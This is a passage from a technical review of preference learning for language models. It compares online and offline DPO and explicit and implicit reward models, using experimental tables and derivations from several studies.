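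**Classification accuracy.** An explicit preference model might classify pairs more accurately than a policy's implicit reward, and pass that accuracy on to the online policy. The proxy preference model was indeed more accurate. It classified about 70% to 90% of its training pairs correctly, while offline policies of the same size peaked at around 70%. It was also more accurate on the new responses that appeared during online training, although its accuracy fell as the policy drifted away from the original data.

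But offline policies, which classified 60% to 70% of the original preference pairs correctly, wrote worse responses than online policies, whose accuracy hovered just below 50%. Among the offline runs, accuracy had little relation to win rate. Rafailov and colleagues also found no such relation in 2024 experiments when they compared models of the same size. A policy may therefore write dull poems even if its implicit reward ranks the livelier of two poems higher.

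One reason is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. A policy can widen that gap by making both less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the chosen responses fell in every kind of run, and most in the offline ones. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and offline training never checks their quality.

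To test whether comparing two responses was the problem, Tang and colleagues discarded the rejected response and fine-tuned the policy on the chosen one. Online training still did better than offline training, except on Chatbot Arena. With this simpler loss, however, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. Coverage may therefore explain the gap for ordinary fine-tuning, while losses that contrast two responses also need responses from the current policy.

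Policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters performed better than the small ones, but online training still did better than offline training on most tasks. On two of the three tasks tested, larger models got much closer to the online result when they trained on shuffled online data. With ordinary offline training, the gap closed more slowly. These were T5 models, an older design, and the trend is too short to show what would happen at the size of current systems.

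### The labeller in the online runs

Tang and colleagues' online policies had fresh responses and an explicit preference model to label them. The ordinary offline policies had neither, so the main comparison can't show which of the two produced the gain. The preference model learned from the same pairs as the offline policies, so it added no human judgements, but it could label responses that no person had labelled.

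It was also a more powerful judge than a standard reward model because it processed both responses together before selecting one. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a model scoring each response separately would have allowed a more controlled comparison.

The shuffling experiment shows that labels from an explicit model are not enough by themselves. The offline policy trained on the same responses as the online policy, with the same labels from the same explicit model, and still performed much worse on most datasets. A test of the reverse case, in which the policy writes fresh responses but no explicit model labels them, is still missing.

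### Fresh responses without an explicit reward model

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran this test at Apple in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They started from Gemma-2B-it, a 2-billion-parameter model that Google had already trained to follow instructions. They trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback and trained a separate explicit reward model on the same dataset.

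Two rounds of iterative DPO followed, using a new set of prompts. In each round, the current policy generated eight responses to every prompt, a labeller scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a new preference pair. The labeller was the implicit reward from the first DPO run in one version and the explicit reward model in the other, and neither changed between rounds.

The table shows how often each model's answers beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, after a correction for length.

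| Stage of training | Implicit reward as labeller | Explicit reward model as labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.88% | 5.88% |
| After offline DPO | 10.09% | 10.09% |
| After one round on fresh responses | 11.02% | 13.56% |
| After two rounds | 11.13% | 13.86% |

Two rounds of training on fresh responses added about 1.0 point without an explicit reward model and 3.8 points with one. Only the labeller differed, so the explicit reward model accounts for the remaining 2.7 points. This is better evidence that reward models matter than any of the PPO comparisons. It also fits Lin and colleagues' separate finding that the implicit reward ranks responses from unfamiliar sources less accurately.

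Even the 1.0-point gain may not come entirely from fresh responses, because those rounds also added new prompts and more training. A side result from Tang and colleagues suggests why the gain was so small. None of the policies they tested did significantly better than guessing at telling which of its own responses was better. Lin and colleagues' first round involved much the same task, because it used the DPO policy's implicit reward to rank that policy's own responses. Picking the best and worst of eight responses is easier than ranking two chosen at random, but many of the labels could still have been wrong.

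The experiment used one small model and one benchmark, with a language model as judge, and the win rates are reported without margins of error. Standard errors on this benchmark are typically a percentage point or more, so the gain from implicit labels could be noise, and the difference between labellers needs replication. Even the best model lost to GPT-4 about six times in seven. At that level, much of the improvement probably came from fixing obvious weaknesses, and it may be weak evidence of an ability to choose between two good pieces of writing.

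### Tasks with no checkable answer

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta kept the labeller fixed and varied how fresh the responses were. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 open-ended requests that people had made to ChatGPT. An existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored several responses to each request, and DPO trained the model on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

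In their set-up, one copy of the model generates the responses while another trains. The researchers never update the generating copy in offline DPO. They update it after every training step in online DPO, and after every 5 or 10 steps in semi-online DPO. They also tested Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method related to PPO that compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

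Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval both use a language model to compare open-ended answers. The AlpacaEval figures have standard errors of 1.0 to 1.5 points, and the Arena-Hard figures have 95% confidence intervals of roughly ±2 points.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (GPT-4 as judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
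| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO gained 26 points on AlpacaEval, and online DPO gained another 30. Both used the same explicit reward model, so the lack of one can't explain why offline DPO did worse. Online DPO and GRPO each scored higher on one benchmark, which suggests that the choice between them matters much less than whether the responses are fresh.

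The responses don't have to be perfectly fresh. Training kept most of the benefit when the copy of the model that writes them was updated every few steps. Similarly, Tang and colleagues found that a little shuffling did no harm. This semi-online training is also easier to run, because the model can write many responses in parallel between updates.

Part of the gap may come from repetition. Each pass through the prompts took 32 steps, so a run of the maximum 1,500 steps would make about 47 passes. The offline policy trained on the same responses in each pass, while the online policy trained on new ones. Tang and colleagues' shuffling result suggests that repetition isn't the whole explanation, but Lanchantin and colleagues didn't run the shuffling test.

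A further experiment on mathematics used no learned reward model. A program checked the answers, and DPO trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. Accuracy on the Math500 benchmark rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO and to 58.7% with online DPO. Fresh responses can therefore help without a reward model if something else labels them reliably, but no program can do that for tone or originality.

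The large gains on open-ended requests are also weaker evidence about taste than they seem. Lanchantin and colleagues took a model they had already trained on mathematics and then trained it on the ChatGPT requests. With GPT-4o as judge, it scored 78.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 62.8% for a model trained only on the requests. They suggest this is because the benchmark includes mathematics and coding questions. The 16-point difference may therefore have little to do with style.

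Their explicit reward model favoured longer answers, so online and semi-online policies learned to write longer ones, which raised their scores. The researchers limited this effect by choosing the saved version of each model with the best reward after adjusting for length. They tested only one starting model. Training on the open-ended requests alone reduced its Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%.

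### Why fixed responses leave gaps

An example in Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 paper shows how offline training can go wrong even when it minimises its loss perfectly. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The dataset contains one label preferring A to B and another preferring B to A, and C never appears. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B have moved equally relative to the reference model. A policy that divides its probability evenly between A and B satisfies this, but so does a policy that puts almost all of it on C. Online training would expose the problem, because the policy would start producing C and the labeller would judge it.

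Theorists call this a problem of coverage, meaning how well the training responses represent those a good policy would produce. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) summarises a theorem by Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO are guaranteed to find the best policy only if their data covers the whole range of possible responses. Online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage because it can generate responses that the dataset lacks.

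Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) calculate how much faster online DPO can learn in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. Each round moves the policy closer to the ideal one, which makes its next batch of responses more informative. To halve its error, an offline learner needs about four times as much data in the worst case, while an online learner needs only a few more batches of the same size.

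Their proof assumes a simplified policy and a labeller that follows people's true preferences exactly. A learned reward model does not, so the proof does not show how much of the advantage remains when the labeller misses a subtle difference. Coverage theory also does not easily explain Tang and colleagues' data-quality test, in which offline training on responses from a strong policy achieved very little, even though those responses should cover the target well.

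*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that fresh responses can reveal ranking mistakes that fixed pairs hide, but that the policy can learn only from what it produces. If a model never writes in a particular voice, the labeller can't favour that voice, however many responses are sampled. A fixed dataset by better writers could include examples of it.

### Can better regularisation close the gap?

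Defenders of offline training can reply that the problem lies in how DPO restrains the policy, and that a better restraint would make fresh responses unnecessary. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, develop this idea. Let Δ be the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Near the start of training, when Δ is small, the DPO loss is approximately

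$$-\log \sigma(\Delta) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\Delta}{2} + \frac{\Delta^2}{8}$$

The middle term widens the gap and the squared term limits it. If the current policy wrote the responses, the squared term acts like the KL penalty in RLHF and pulls the policy towards the reference model. If the responses are fixed, it restrains the policy only on those responses, and the effect weakens as the policy moves away from them.

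Nguyen and colleagues' remedy is importance sampling, which gives more weight to the fixed responses that the current policy is still likely to write. For each response in a pair, they divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, then multiply the two ratios. If training has halved the probability of each response, the pair gets a quarter of its original weight. They also cap the weights so that a few pairs don't dominate.

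The tests used Llama 3.2 3B. On Reddit summaries with a weak KL constraint, most of the other offline methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse. The weighted version kept improving or levelled off, and stayed closer to the reference model. On Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for standard DPO. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 6.3%, compared with 5.8% for DPO and 6.9% for another regularised method.

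The results again depended heavily on the judge. A version of DPO with a length penalty came second on the dialogues when a reward model judged the answers and last when GPT-4 did.

These results show that offline DPO can waste less of its data and avoid some over-optimisation, but not that it can match online training, because Nguyen and colleagues compared their method only with other offline ones. Part of the method's benefit also comes from stopping early. As the policy drifts from the fixed responses, their weights shrink and training slows, which prevents further damage but teaches the policy nothing new.

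Another approach, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), gets closer to online training without adding a reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes HyPO as applying the DPO loss to fixed pairs but measuring the KL penalty on new responses from the current policy. Those responses need no labels because the penalty depends only on their probabilities. HyPO can therefore pull a policy back towards the reference model when the policy drifts into a new habit. It can't measure whether readers like the habit, and neither can importance sampling if no response in the dataset contains it.

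## How well the implicit reward ranks unseen responses

Lin and colleagues used an explicit reward model, and then a DPO policy's implicit reward, to rank new responses that no person had labelled. The explicit model's rankings produced the better policy, most likely because it ranks unfamiliar responses more accurately. Researchers can check this by fitting both rewards to the same preference pairs and comparing how accurately they rank new responses.

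This test isolates the effect of how the reward is computed. It only partly answers the question, though, because Tang and colleagues' results show that a policy that ranks responses well may still write badly.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin and colleagues appear to have been the first to run this test systematically. They trained both an explicit reward model and a DPO policy from each of three instruction-tuned models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) on each of three datasets (Anthropic's dialogues, Chatbot Arena conversations and UltraFeedback). They then tested the two on unseen pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five others, which included summaries and long answers to questions from a Reddit forum.

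The table gives ranking accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three training datasets.

| Starting model | Familiar data, implicit | Familiar data, explicit | Unfamiliar data, implicit | Unfamiliar data, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4 | 74.5 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8 | 77.6 | 64.1 | 67.3 |

On familiar data, the explicit reward model and the implicit reward performed about equally, with the explicit model scoring higher in 52% of the runs. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model scored higher in over 90% of the runs, and the implicit reward was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 at most. Guessing would score 50%, so the explicit models were only about 16 points better than chance on unfamiliar data, and the implicit rewards' advantage over chance was roughly a sixth smaller.

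The 90% figure probably counts each run's average over its five unfamiliar datasets, because the results on single datasets were less one-sided. For Gemma-2B, the implicit reward came out ahead in 4 of 15 cases, once by less than a tenth of a point. It did slightly better, for example, when trained on Chatbot Arena and tested on UltraFeedback or Nectar, which also consist of chat. It fell about 5 points behind when trained on Anthropic's dialogues and tested on Nectar or Chatbot Arena.

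Because datasets differ in many ways at once, Lin and colleagues also changed one thing at a time. To vary the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. Then they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and had Llama 3 8B write new responses, which GPT-4 labelled. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit model in both tests. The second test resembles iterative DPO, where the labelling model is repeatedly applied to responses unlike those it was trained on.

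These datasets mix close comparisons with obvious ones, and Lin and colleagues did not separate them. The 3-point drop could therefore come from either kind or both.

### What one training example does to each reward

The two rewards differ only in their formulas, so Razin and colleagues looked there for the cause of the gap:

$$r(x, y) = u \cdot h(x, y), \qquad \hat{r}(x, y) = \beta \sum_k \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

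In the explicit reward, on the left, h is the hidden representation of the whole prompt and response, and u is a list of learned weights. In the implicit reward, $y_k$ is the response's k-th token and $y_{<k}$ are the tokens before it.

Now suppose that training takes one small step on a single preference pair. How does that step change the reward of some other response y′ to another prompt x′? To keep the algebra manageable, Razin and colleagues assume that training leaves the hidden representations alone and adjusts only the final layer. For the explicit reward model, the change is

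$$\Delta r(x', y') = \eta\, g \; h(x', y') \cdot \big(h(x, y_c) - h(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here η is the learning rate, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the reward currently ranks the rejected response above the chosen one. The reward of the new response rises if its representation is more closely aligned with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's. The exact words matter only through the representation, and language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings similarly, so what is learned from one wording can carry over to another.

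The change in the implicit reward compares the two texts token by token. For small η it is approximately

$$\Delta \hat{r}(x', y') \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \Big[ \sum_{k,l} \rho_{kl}(y_c)\; h(x', y'_{<k}) \cdot h(x, y_{c,<l}) - \sum_{k,l} \rho_{kl}(y_r)\; h(x', y'_{<k}) \cdot h(x, y_{r,<l}) \Big]$$

The similarity of representations still appears, but now a coefficient ρ multiplies it for every pair of positions, and ρ can be negative. Take a token a in the new response and a token b in the training response. Let p be the model's distribution over next tokens at a's position, and q its distribution at b's position. Then

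$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - q(a) - p(b) + \sum_v p(v)\, q(v)$$

where the first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose that at both positions the model gives "sure" and "certainly" a probability of 40% each and spreads the remaining 20% thinly over many other words. The last term is then about 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32. If both responses use "sure", ρ is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.52. If the training response uses "sure" and the new one uses "certainly", ρ is −0.48.

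So when a chosen response contains "sure", this term raises the implicit reward of similar responses that use "sure" and lowers that of similar responses that use "certainly". Next-token probabilities must add up to one, so making one word more likely makes others that could fill the same place less likely, most clearly its synonyms. Training can therefore lower the reward of a response that means the same as the one raters chose.

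### A theorem about words the training data lacks

Razin and colleagues prove this for a much simplified case. Besides fixed representations, they assume that every response is a single token, that both rewards can fit the training pairs perfectly, and that the learning rate is small enough. The test pairs consist of tokens that appear in no training response.

Under these assumptions, both rewards learn the training pairs perfectly, but the implicit reward scores exactly 50% on the test pairs, however long training lasts. The model's final layer has a separate list of weights for each token in the vocabulary. With one-token responses, the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' weights, so training never changes any other token's weights. Two unseen tokens therefore keep the equal implicit rewards they started with, and each tie counts as half a correct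 answer.

The explicit reward model uses one list of weights for all responses, so each training pair affects how it scores every other pair. The theorem shows that the model eventually ranks a test pair correctly if the line that separates chosen from rejected training responses by the widest margin also ranks it correctly. If the representations don't place good unseen responses on the same side of that line as good training responses, the explicit model will fail as well.

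An implicit reward is unlikely to score 50% in practice, because real responses contain hundreds of tokens and most common words appear somewhere in a large dataset. Experiments are needed to measure the size of the error, since the theorem identifies only its direction.

### Reworded answers

In the first experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They then trained four small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 80 prompts, adjusting each model's whole network, not only its final layer. They tested the models on the original responses and on reworded ones, such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope".

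The explicit reward models and the implicit rewards both ordered the original responses perfectly. On the reworded ones, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit rewards were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. The implicit rewards had learned something that led them to favour the worse response.

The choice of wording may have exaggerated this reversal. Two of the four rejected responses begin with "My", and so do both of the reworded responses that agree. Training should make "My" less likely as an opening word, which would count against the correct answer in every test pair. That would still be a failure caused by surface wording, as Razin and colleagues argue, but other paraphrases might not produce such a complete reversal.

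Their second experiment is closer to ordinary practice. They trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and tested them on 200 unseen pairs. They then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase all the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. Three more test sets covered mathematics and code. Two of them came from *RewardBench* (2024), the chat, reasoning and safety benchmark that Ivison and colleagues used to measure their reward models. The table gives ranking accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs of each of the six models.

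| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Mathematics, from *RewardBench* | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, from RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Code, from *RewardBench* | 75.4 | 83.0 |

The explicit models did better on all four versions of UltraFeedback. The explicit models averaged 66.5% over the three rewritten versions, compared with 60.2% for the implicit rewards. Razin and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward is less robust to changes in wording.

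The figures support a weaker conclusion. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit models' scores by 6.5 points and the implicit rewards' by 6.7, which is about the same. Translation lowered the explicit models' scores by about 10 points and the implicit rewards' by only about 3. The implicit rewards scored lower on the reworded pairs mainly because they had already scored lower on the originals. Their smaller drop under translation is partly because they started closer to chance. As a share of their lead over chance, they lost more than the explicit models under paraphrasing, but not under translation.

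Razin and colleagues answer that the original test pairs already involve a change of wording, because unseen responses contain familiar kinds of content in new words. This is reasonable, and their theory predicts it. But it means the main evidence from chat data is the 10.6-point gap on ordinary unseen pairs, and that gap could have other causes.

After training on 1,000 pairs from the RewardMATH dataset, the explicit reward models and the implicit rewards both ordered 97% of unseen RewardMATH pairs correctly. On mathematics from *RewardBench*, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit rewards 51.5%. Razin and colleagues treat the change of dataset as a change of wording within one subject, but the two datasets were collected separately and may differ in other ways too.

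Other experiments tested rival explanations. Averaging the representations of all the tokens in a response made little difference to an explicit reward model, and training without a reference model made little difference to an implicit one. An experiment on finding routes through graphs gave evidence against the idea that the implicit reward does worse because the model must learn to write as well as to judge. The last test was of an explicit model with no scoring layer, whose reward is the probability of "Yes" when it is asked whether a response is good. It scored 71.4% on UltraFeedback and 66.6% on the rewritten versions, much like the standard explicit models. Reading the whole response before scoring it seems to help.

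### A change of subject

The last three rows of the table favour the implicit reward. After training on chat, it averaged 72.0% on tests of mathematics and code, compared with 62.1% for the explicit models. On one of the mathematics sets, the explicit models were barely better than guessing. Razin and colleagues don't explain this, and they leave open whether the implicit reward consistently does better under some conditions.

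Lin and colleagues' results on *RewardBench* complicate the matter. They tested only Gemma-2B, after training on each of three datasets.

| Training data | Overall, implicit | Overall, explicit | Reasoning, implicit | Reasoning, explicit | Hard chat, implicit | Hard chat, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 60.1 | 56.3 | 73.6 | 62.0 | 37.5 | 35.9 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 61.6 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 70.3 | 47.7 | 40.4 |
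| UltraFeedback | 63.8 | 69.4 | 71.7 | 83.0 | 39.1 | 46.6 |

After training on UltraFeedback, Lin and colleagues' explicit model beat the implicit reward by 11 points on reasoning, which consists of mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues trained on the same dataset and found the opposite. One difference is that Lin and colleagues used roughly 100,000 examples and Razin and colleagues used 2,000. The implicit reward scored fairly similarly in the two studies, while the explicit model scored much higher in the larger one. Perhaps an explicit reward model needs more data before its judgements carry over to a new subject. If so, the implicit reward's advantage on new subjects may be confined to small training sets.

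The hard chat section probably tests nuance more than the others do, and its results give no reason to prefer either reward. Each scored higher in some rows, and all six scores were below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Why the studies disagree about familiar data

The studies also disagree about unseen pairs from the training dataset. Lin and colleagues found that the implicit and explicit rewards ranked these pairs equally well, while Razin and colleagues found that the explicit model did better in every comparison, with a lead of 10.6 points on chat.

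The choice of dataset explains part of this. Lin and colleagues found that the implicit and explicit rewards tied on average across three datasets. With the two 7-billion-parameter models, some of the implicit reward's best results came on Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's dialogues. On UltraFeedback, the only chat dataset that Razin and colleagues trained on, the explicit reward led by 2.7 points with Gemma-2B and 2.6 with Gemma-7B, and the two were level with Mistral-7B as the base model.

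That still leaves a gap of nearly 3 points in one study and over 10 in the other, which the amount of training data could explain. With 2,000 pairs, many of the words and phrases in a test response will be rare or absent in training, which is the situation the theorem describes. With 100,000 examples, far fewer will be. Razin and colleagues also made five passes through their data, until both rewards fitted more than 99% of the training pairs, while Lin and colleagues made one pass for the explicit models and two for DPO. Razin and colleagues found the same pattern with other values of β and the learning rate, but they didn't vary the number of pairs, so this explanation remains a guess. It matters because developers usually train on far more than 2,000 pairs.

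### Results from other models

Comparisons of released models give less consistent results. *RewardBench* scored many DPO-trained models alongside explicit reward models and reported that the results "flatter the recent DPO methods", except on test sets taken from earlier preference datasets. By design, the chosen response in the benchmark is usually no longer than the rejected one, so a preference for length can't explain the good scores. But as Lin and colleagues point out, such benchmarks don't control for what each model was trained on. A DPO model may score well because its developers had better data.

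*RM-Bench* (2024) did control for this. It tested Tülu 2.5 models, which Ivison and colleagues had trained from a 13-billion-parameter base. For each of four preference datasets, it compared a DPO model with a sequence-classifier reward model, the standard explicit kind. The DPO model was more accurate in all four comparisons. The classifiers were weak baselines, scoring between 52.2% and 60.1%, but the result is still the opposite of what Lin and colleagues found, and it comes from larger models.

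The benchmark tests whether a reward is sensitive to small changes in content and unaffected by differences in style. A reward that didn't measure prose quality could do very well on it, so it is not the test of nuanced judgement that the phrase "Subtlety and Style" in its subtitle suggests.

*RM-Bench* attributes the DPO models' lead to the reference model, and *RewardBench* found that DPO models did clearly worse when scored without one. This doesn't contradict Razin and colleagues, who left the reference model out of both training and scoring. When a model is trained relative to a reference, its judgements are reflected in how far its probabilities shift from the reference's, and its raw probabilities mostly reflect how ordinary a text is.

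Explicit reward models are also less robust to rewording than Razin and colleagues' first experiment suggests. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 26 released reward models on chat pairs from *RM-Bench*. They changed the responses in ways that should not affect the verdict and measured whether each model became less confident in the preferred response. Of the 21 explicit models that output a score, 17 lost a statistically significant amount of confidence when words were replaced with synonyms, and 18 did after translation.

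Only two of the 26 models were DPO models. The 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model showed no significant loss of confidence under any of the ten changes that Zang and colleagues tried. SOLAR, with 10.7 billion parameters, lost confidence whenever they changed the style of the responses, and most of all when they added headings and lists. The models were trained on different data, and because the test measures lost confidence, a model that was never confident can pass it easily. The test therefore can't show which type of reward is more robust, but it does show that an explicit reward model can also depend heavily on wording.

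The comparisons that hold the training data constant use models of at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They show no clear trend with size. Lin and colleagues' average gap on unfamiliar data fell from 3.7 points with Gemma-2B to 1.4 with Gemma-7B, but it was 3.2 with Mistral-7B.

### When the wording is the quality

All these tests of rewording assume that a good reward ranks a response and its paraphrase the same. This assumption is right for questions of fact or good advice. If raters prefer an explanation because it is correct, a reward that changes its ranking because of a synonym does not measure what they value, and it may train a policy to use high-scoring phrases instead of giving good answers.

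Judgements of style, by contrast, often depend on the wording that a paraphrase discards. In one of Lambert's two poems, the goldfish grows an ocean in her heart. "The fish became more hopeful" means roughly the same but isn't poetic. Sensitivity to wording might therefore help the implicit reward judge prose, but none of these studies tests this, so what follows is inference.

The mathematics gives some reason to expect the implicit reward to learn stylistic preferences. The coefficient ρ tends to be negative for two words that could fill the same place, and much of style is choosing between such words. If raters consistently prefer "use" to "utilise", or dislike a stock opening, the same tokens will recur across many pairs, and the implicit reward should pick up the preference readily. This would be useful for training a model to keep a consistent tone or follow a house style.

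The implicit reward may have trouble judging originality. A fresh image combines words in a way that the training pairs probably lack, so a reward that generalises through shared tokens has little evidence for scoring it. The reward may also favour phrases because they appeared often in chosen responses, and frequent use turns phrases into clichés. An explicit reward model can also be sensitive to wording. Its hidden representation comes from a network that reads every token, so a line and its paraphrase can still receive different scores.

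*RMGAP* comes closest to testing this, by measuring how well rewards rank responses that differ in style. Language models wrote four responses to each request, varying their formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, and then wrote a new prompt to suit each response. For instance, the reward should rank the terse, formal answer first when the prompt requests a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and the long, casual one first when it requests a talk to teenagers at a safety workshop.

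*RMGAP* includes an explicit reward model and a DPO model from the Tülu 3 series, both with 8 billion parameters and built on the same base. The explicit model ordered 62.7% of pairs correctly and the DPO model 55.4%. On writing tasks the scores were 62.4% and 56.0%. The explicit model picked the best of all four responses 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 31.1%, compared with 25% for guessing.

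If sensitivity to wording helped a lot in judging style, the DPO model should have done better than this. However, the models may have been trained on different data despite sharing a base, and the prompts and responses are all synthetic. The prompts also make the requested style clear, so style becomes an instruction to follow. It is easier to recognise that an answer is casual, as the prompt requested, than to tell which of two casual answers has the better voice.

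## When DPO and reward-model training lead to the same policy, and when they do not

In the ranking experiments, explicit and implicit rewards fitted to the same pairs often disagreed about new responses, even though Rafailov and colleagues had derived DPO from the RLHF objective. The derivation describes ideal training, which real training only approximates. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what the ideal requires. RLHF and DPO both reach the best possible policy if four conditions hold:

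- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The preference data covers every relevant response, with enough labels to show how often people prefer one to another.
- The explicit reward model can represent the true reward, and the policy can represent the best policy for that reward.
- Training finds the exact optimum at every stage.

With unlimited data, the explicit reward model recovers the true reward gaps between responses. The best policy for those gaps is the one in DPO's derivation, which makes each response's probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β). DPO fits an implicit reward with the same gaps, and only one policy corresponds to them, so both methods lead to the same policy.

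The Bradley–Terry condition matters least for comparing RLHF and DPO, because both rely on it. If readers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward can represent their preferences. But as long as the explicit and implicit rewards can represent the same set of functions, both methods will learn the same approximation of those preferences. If the other conditions fail, the two methods can lead to different policies.

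### Responses that nobody compared

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* contains an example much like the one in Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 paper, where a policy could minimise the DPO loss by favouring a response missing from the data. Here the reference model gives the first two of three responses a probability of 50% each and the third zero. The dataset contains a single pair, in which the rater preferred the first response to the second. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

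$$\log\left(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\right)$$

The DPO loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero and a is not. A policy that gives the first response 10% and the third 90% therefore fits the data perfectly. RLHF can't produce this policy because its optimum multiplies the reference probabilities. The third response has a reference probability of zero, so it stays at zero and the first response gets 100%. Xu and colleagues conclude that every policy RLHF can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that the reverse is false.

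That conclusion depends on the reference model giving the third response zero probability. A language model gives every sequence of tokens a positive probability, and Rafailov and colleagues assumed this when they proved that implicit rewards lose no expressive power. Suppose instead that the reference model gives the third response 1% and the others 49.5% each. The single preference pair doesn't constrain an explicit reward model's score for the third response either, so that score could be anything. At β = 0.1, a score 0.61 above the first response's would be enough to make the 10% and 90% policy the optimum for RLHF too. When the reference probabilities are all positive, the data rules out the same policies for both methods.

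The methods can still differ in which of the remaining policies they find. Xu and colleagues tested this with eight prompts, eight responses and small neural networks. For one response that the data didn't cover, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The explicit reward model also overrated some responses outside the data, but PPO kept their probabilities low. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which PPO applies to the responses it generates during training. The penalty limits the effect of a wrong score without correcting it.

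Even when the preference data has poor coverage, the policy preserves the distinctions between responses that people compared. It still ranks the first response above the second, however much probability the third response gains. The risk is that the policy starts producing kinds of responses that people never compared, and an explicit reward model helps with those only if it happens to score them correctly.

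Good coverage also requires labels in both directions for each pair, because without them the loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shows that when every pair has a single label, as in Anthropic's dialogues, DPO can minimise its loss by pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever the reference model and β. An explicit reward model with unbounded scores has a similar problem, because a large enough gap outweighs any KL penalty.

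### A policy that can't express the preferences

DPO can go wrong even with unlimited data on every response, if the policy isn't flexible enough. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO looks for the implicit reward closest to the true one among those that the policy can express:

$$\min_{\hat{r}} \; \sum_{i,j} n_{ij} \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{ij} \,\|\, \hat{p}_{ij}\big)$$

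Here $p^*_{ij}$ is the true chance that people prefer response i to response j, $\hat{p}_{ij}$ is the implicit reward's estimate of that chance, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of pairs comparing them. The counts don't matter if the policy can match every true preference. Otherwise, DPO fits the rarer comparisons less well to fit the common ones better.

Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so B is the best. The policy has only one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities in the ratio

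$$e^{\theta} : e^{-\theta} : 1$$

At θ = 0, the policy is the reference model, and A, B and C are equally likely. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and lowering it does the opposite. The true rewards favour both A and B over C, but no value of θ makes both more likely than C.

Now suppose that nearly all the pairs compare A with C. A's true reward is 1 higher than C's, so DPO sets the implicit gap between them to 1. This gap is βθ, so θ is 1 when β is 1. But this value of θ also gives B an implicit reward 1 below C's. DPO therefore learns the order A, C, B, which puts the best response last. The table compares the DPO policy with the policy that maximises the RLHF objective when the reward model is accurate and β is again 1.

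| | True reward | Reference model | DPO, with mostly A–C pairs | RLHF, with accurate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 33% | 67% | 9% |
| B | 2 | 33% | 9% | 66% |
| C | 0 | 33% | 24% | 25% |
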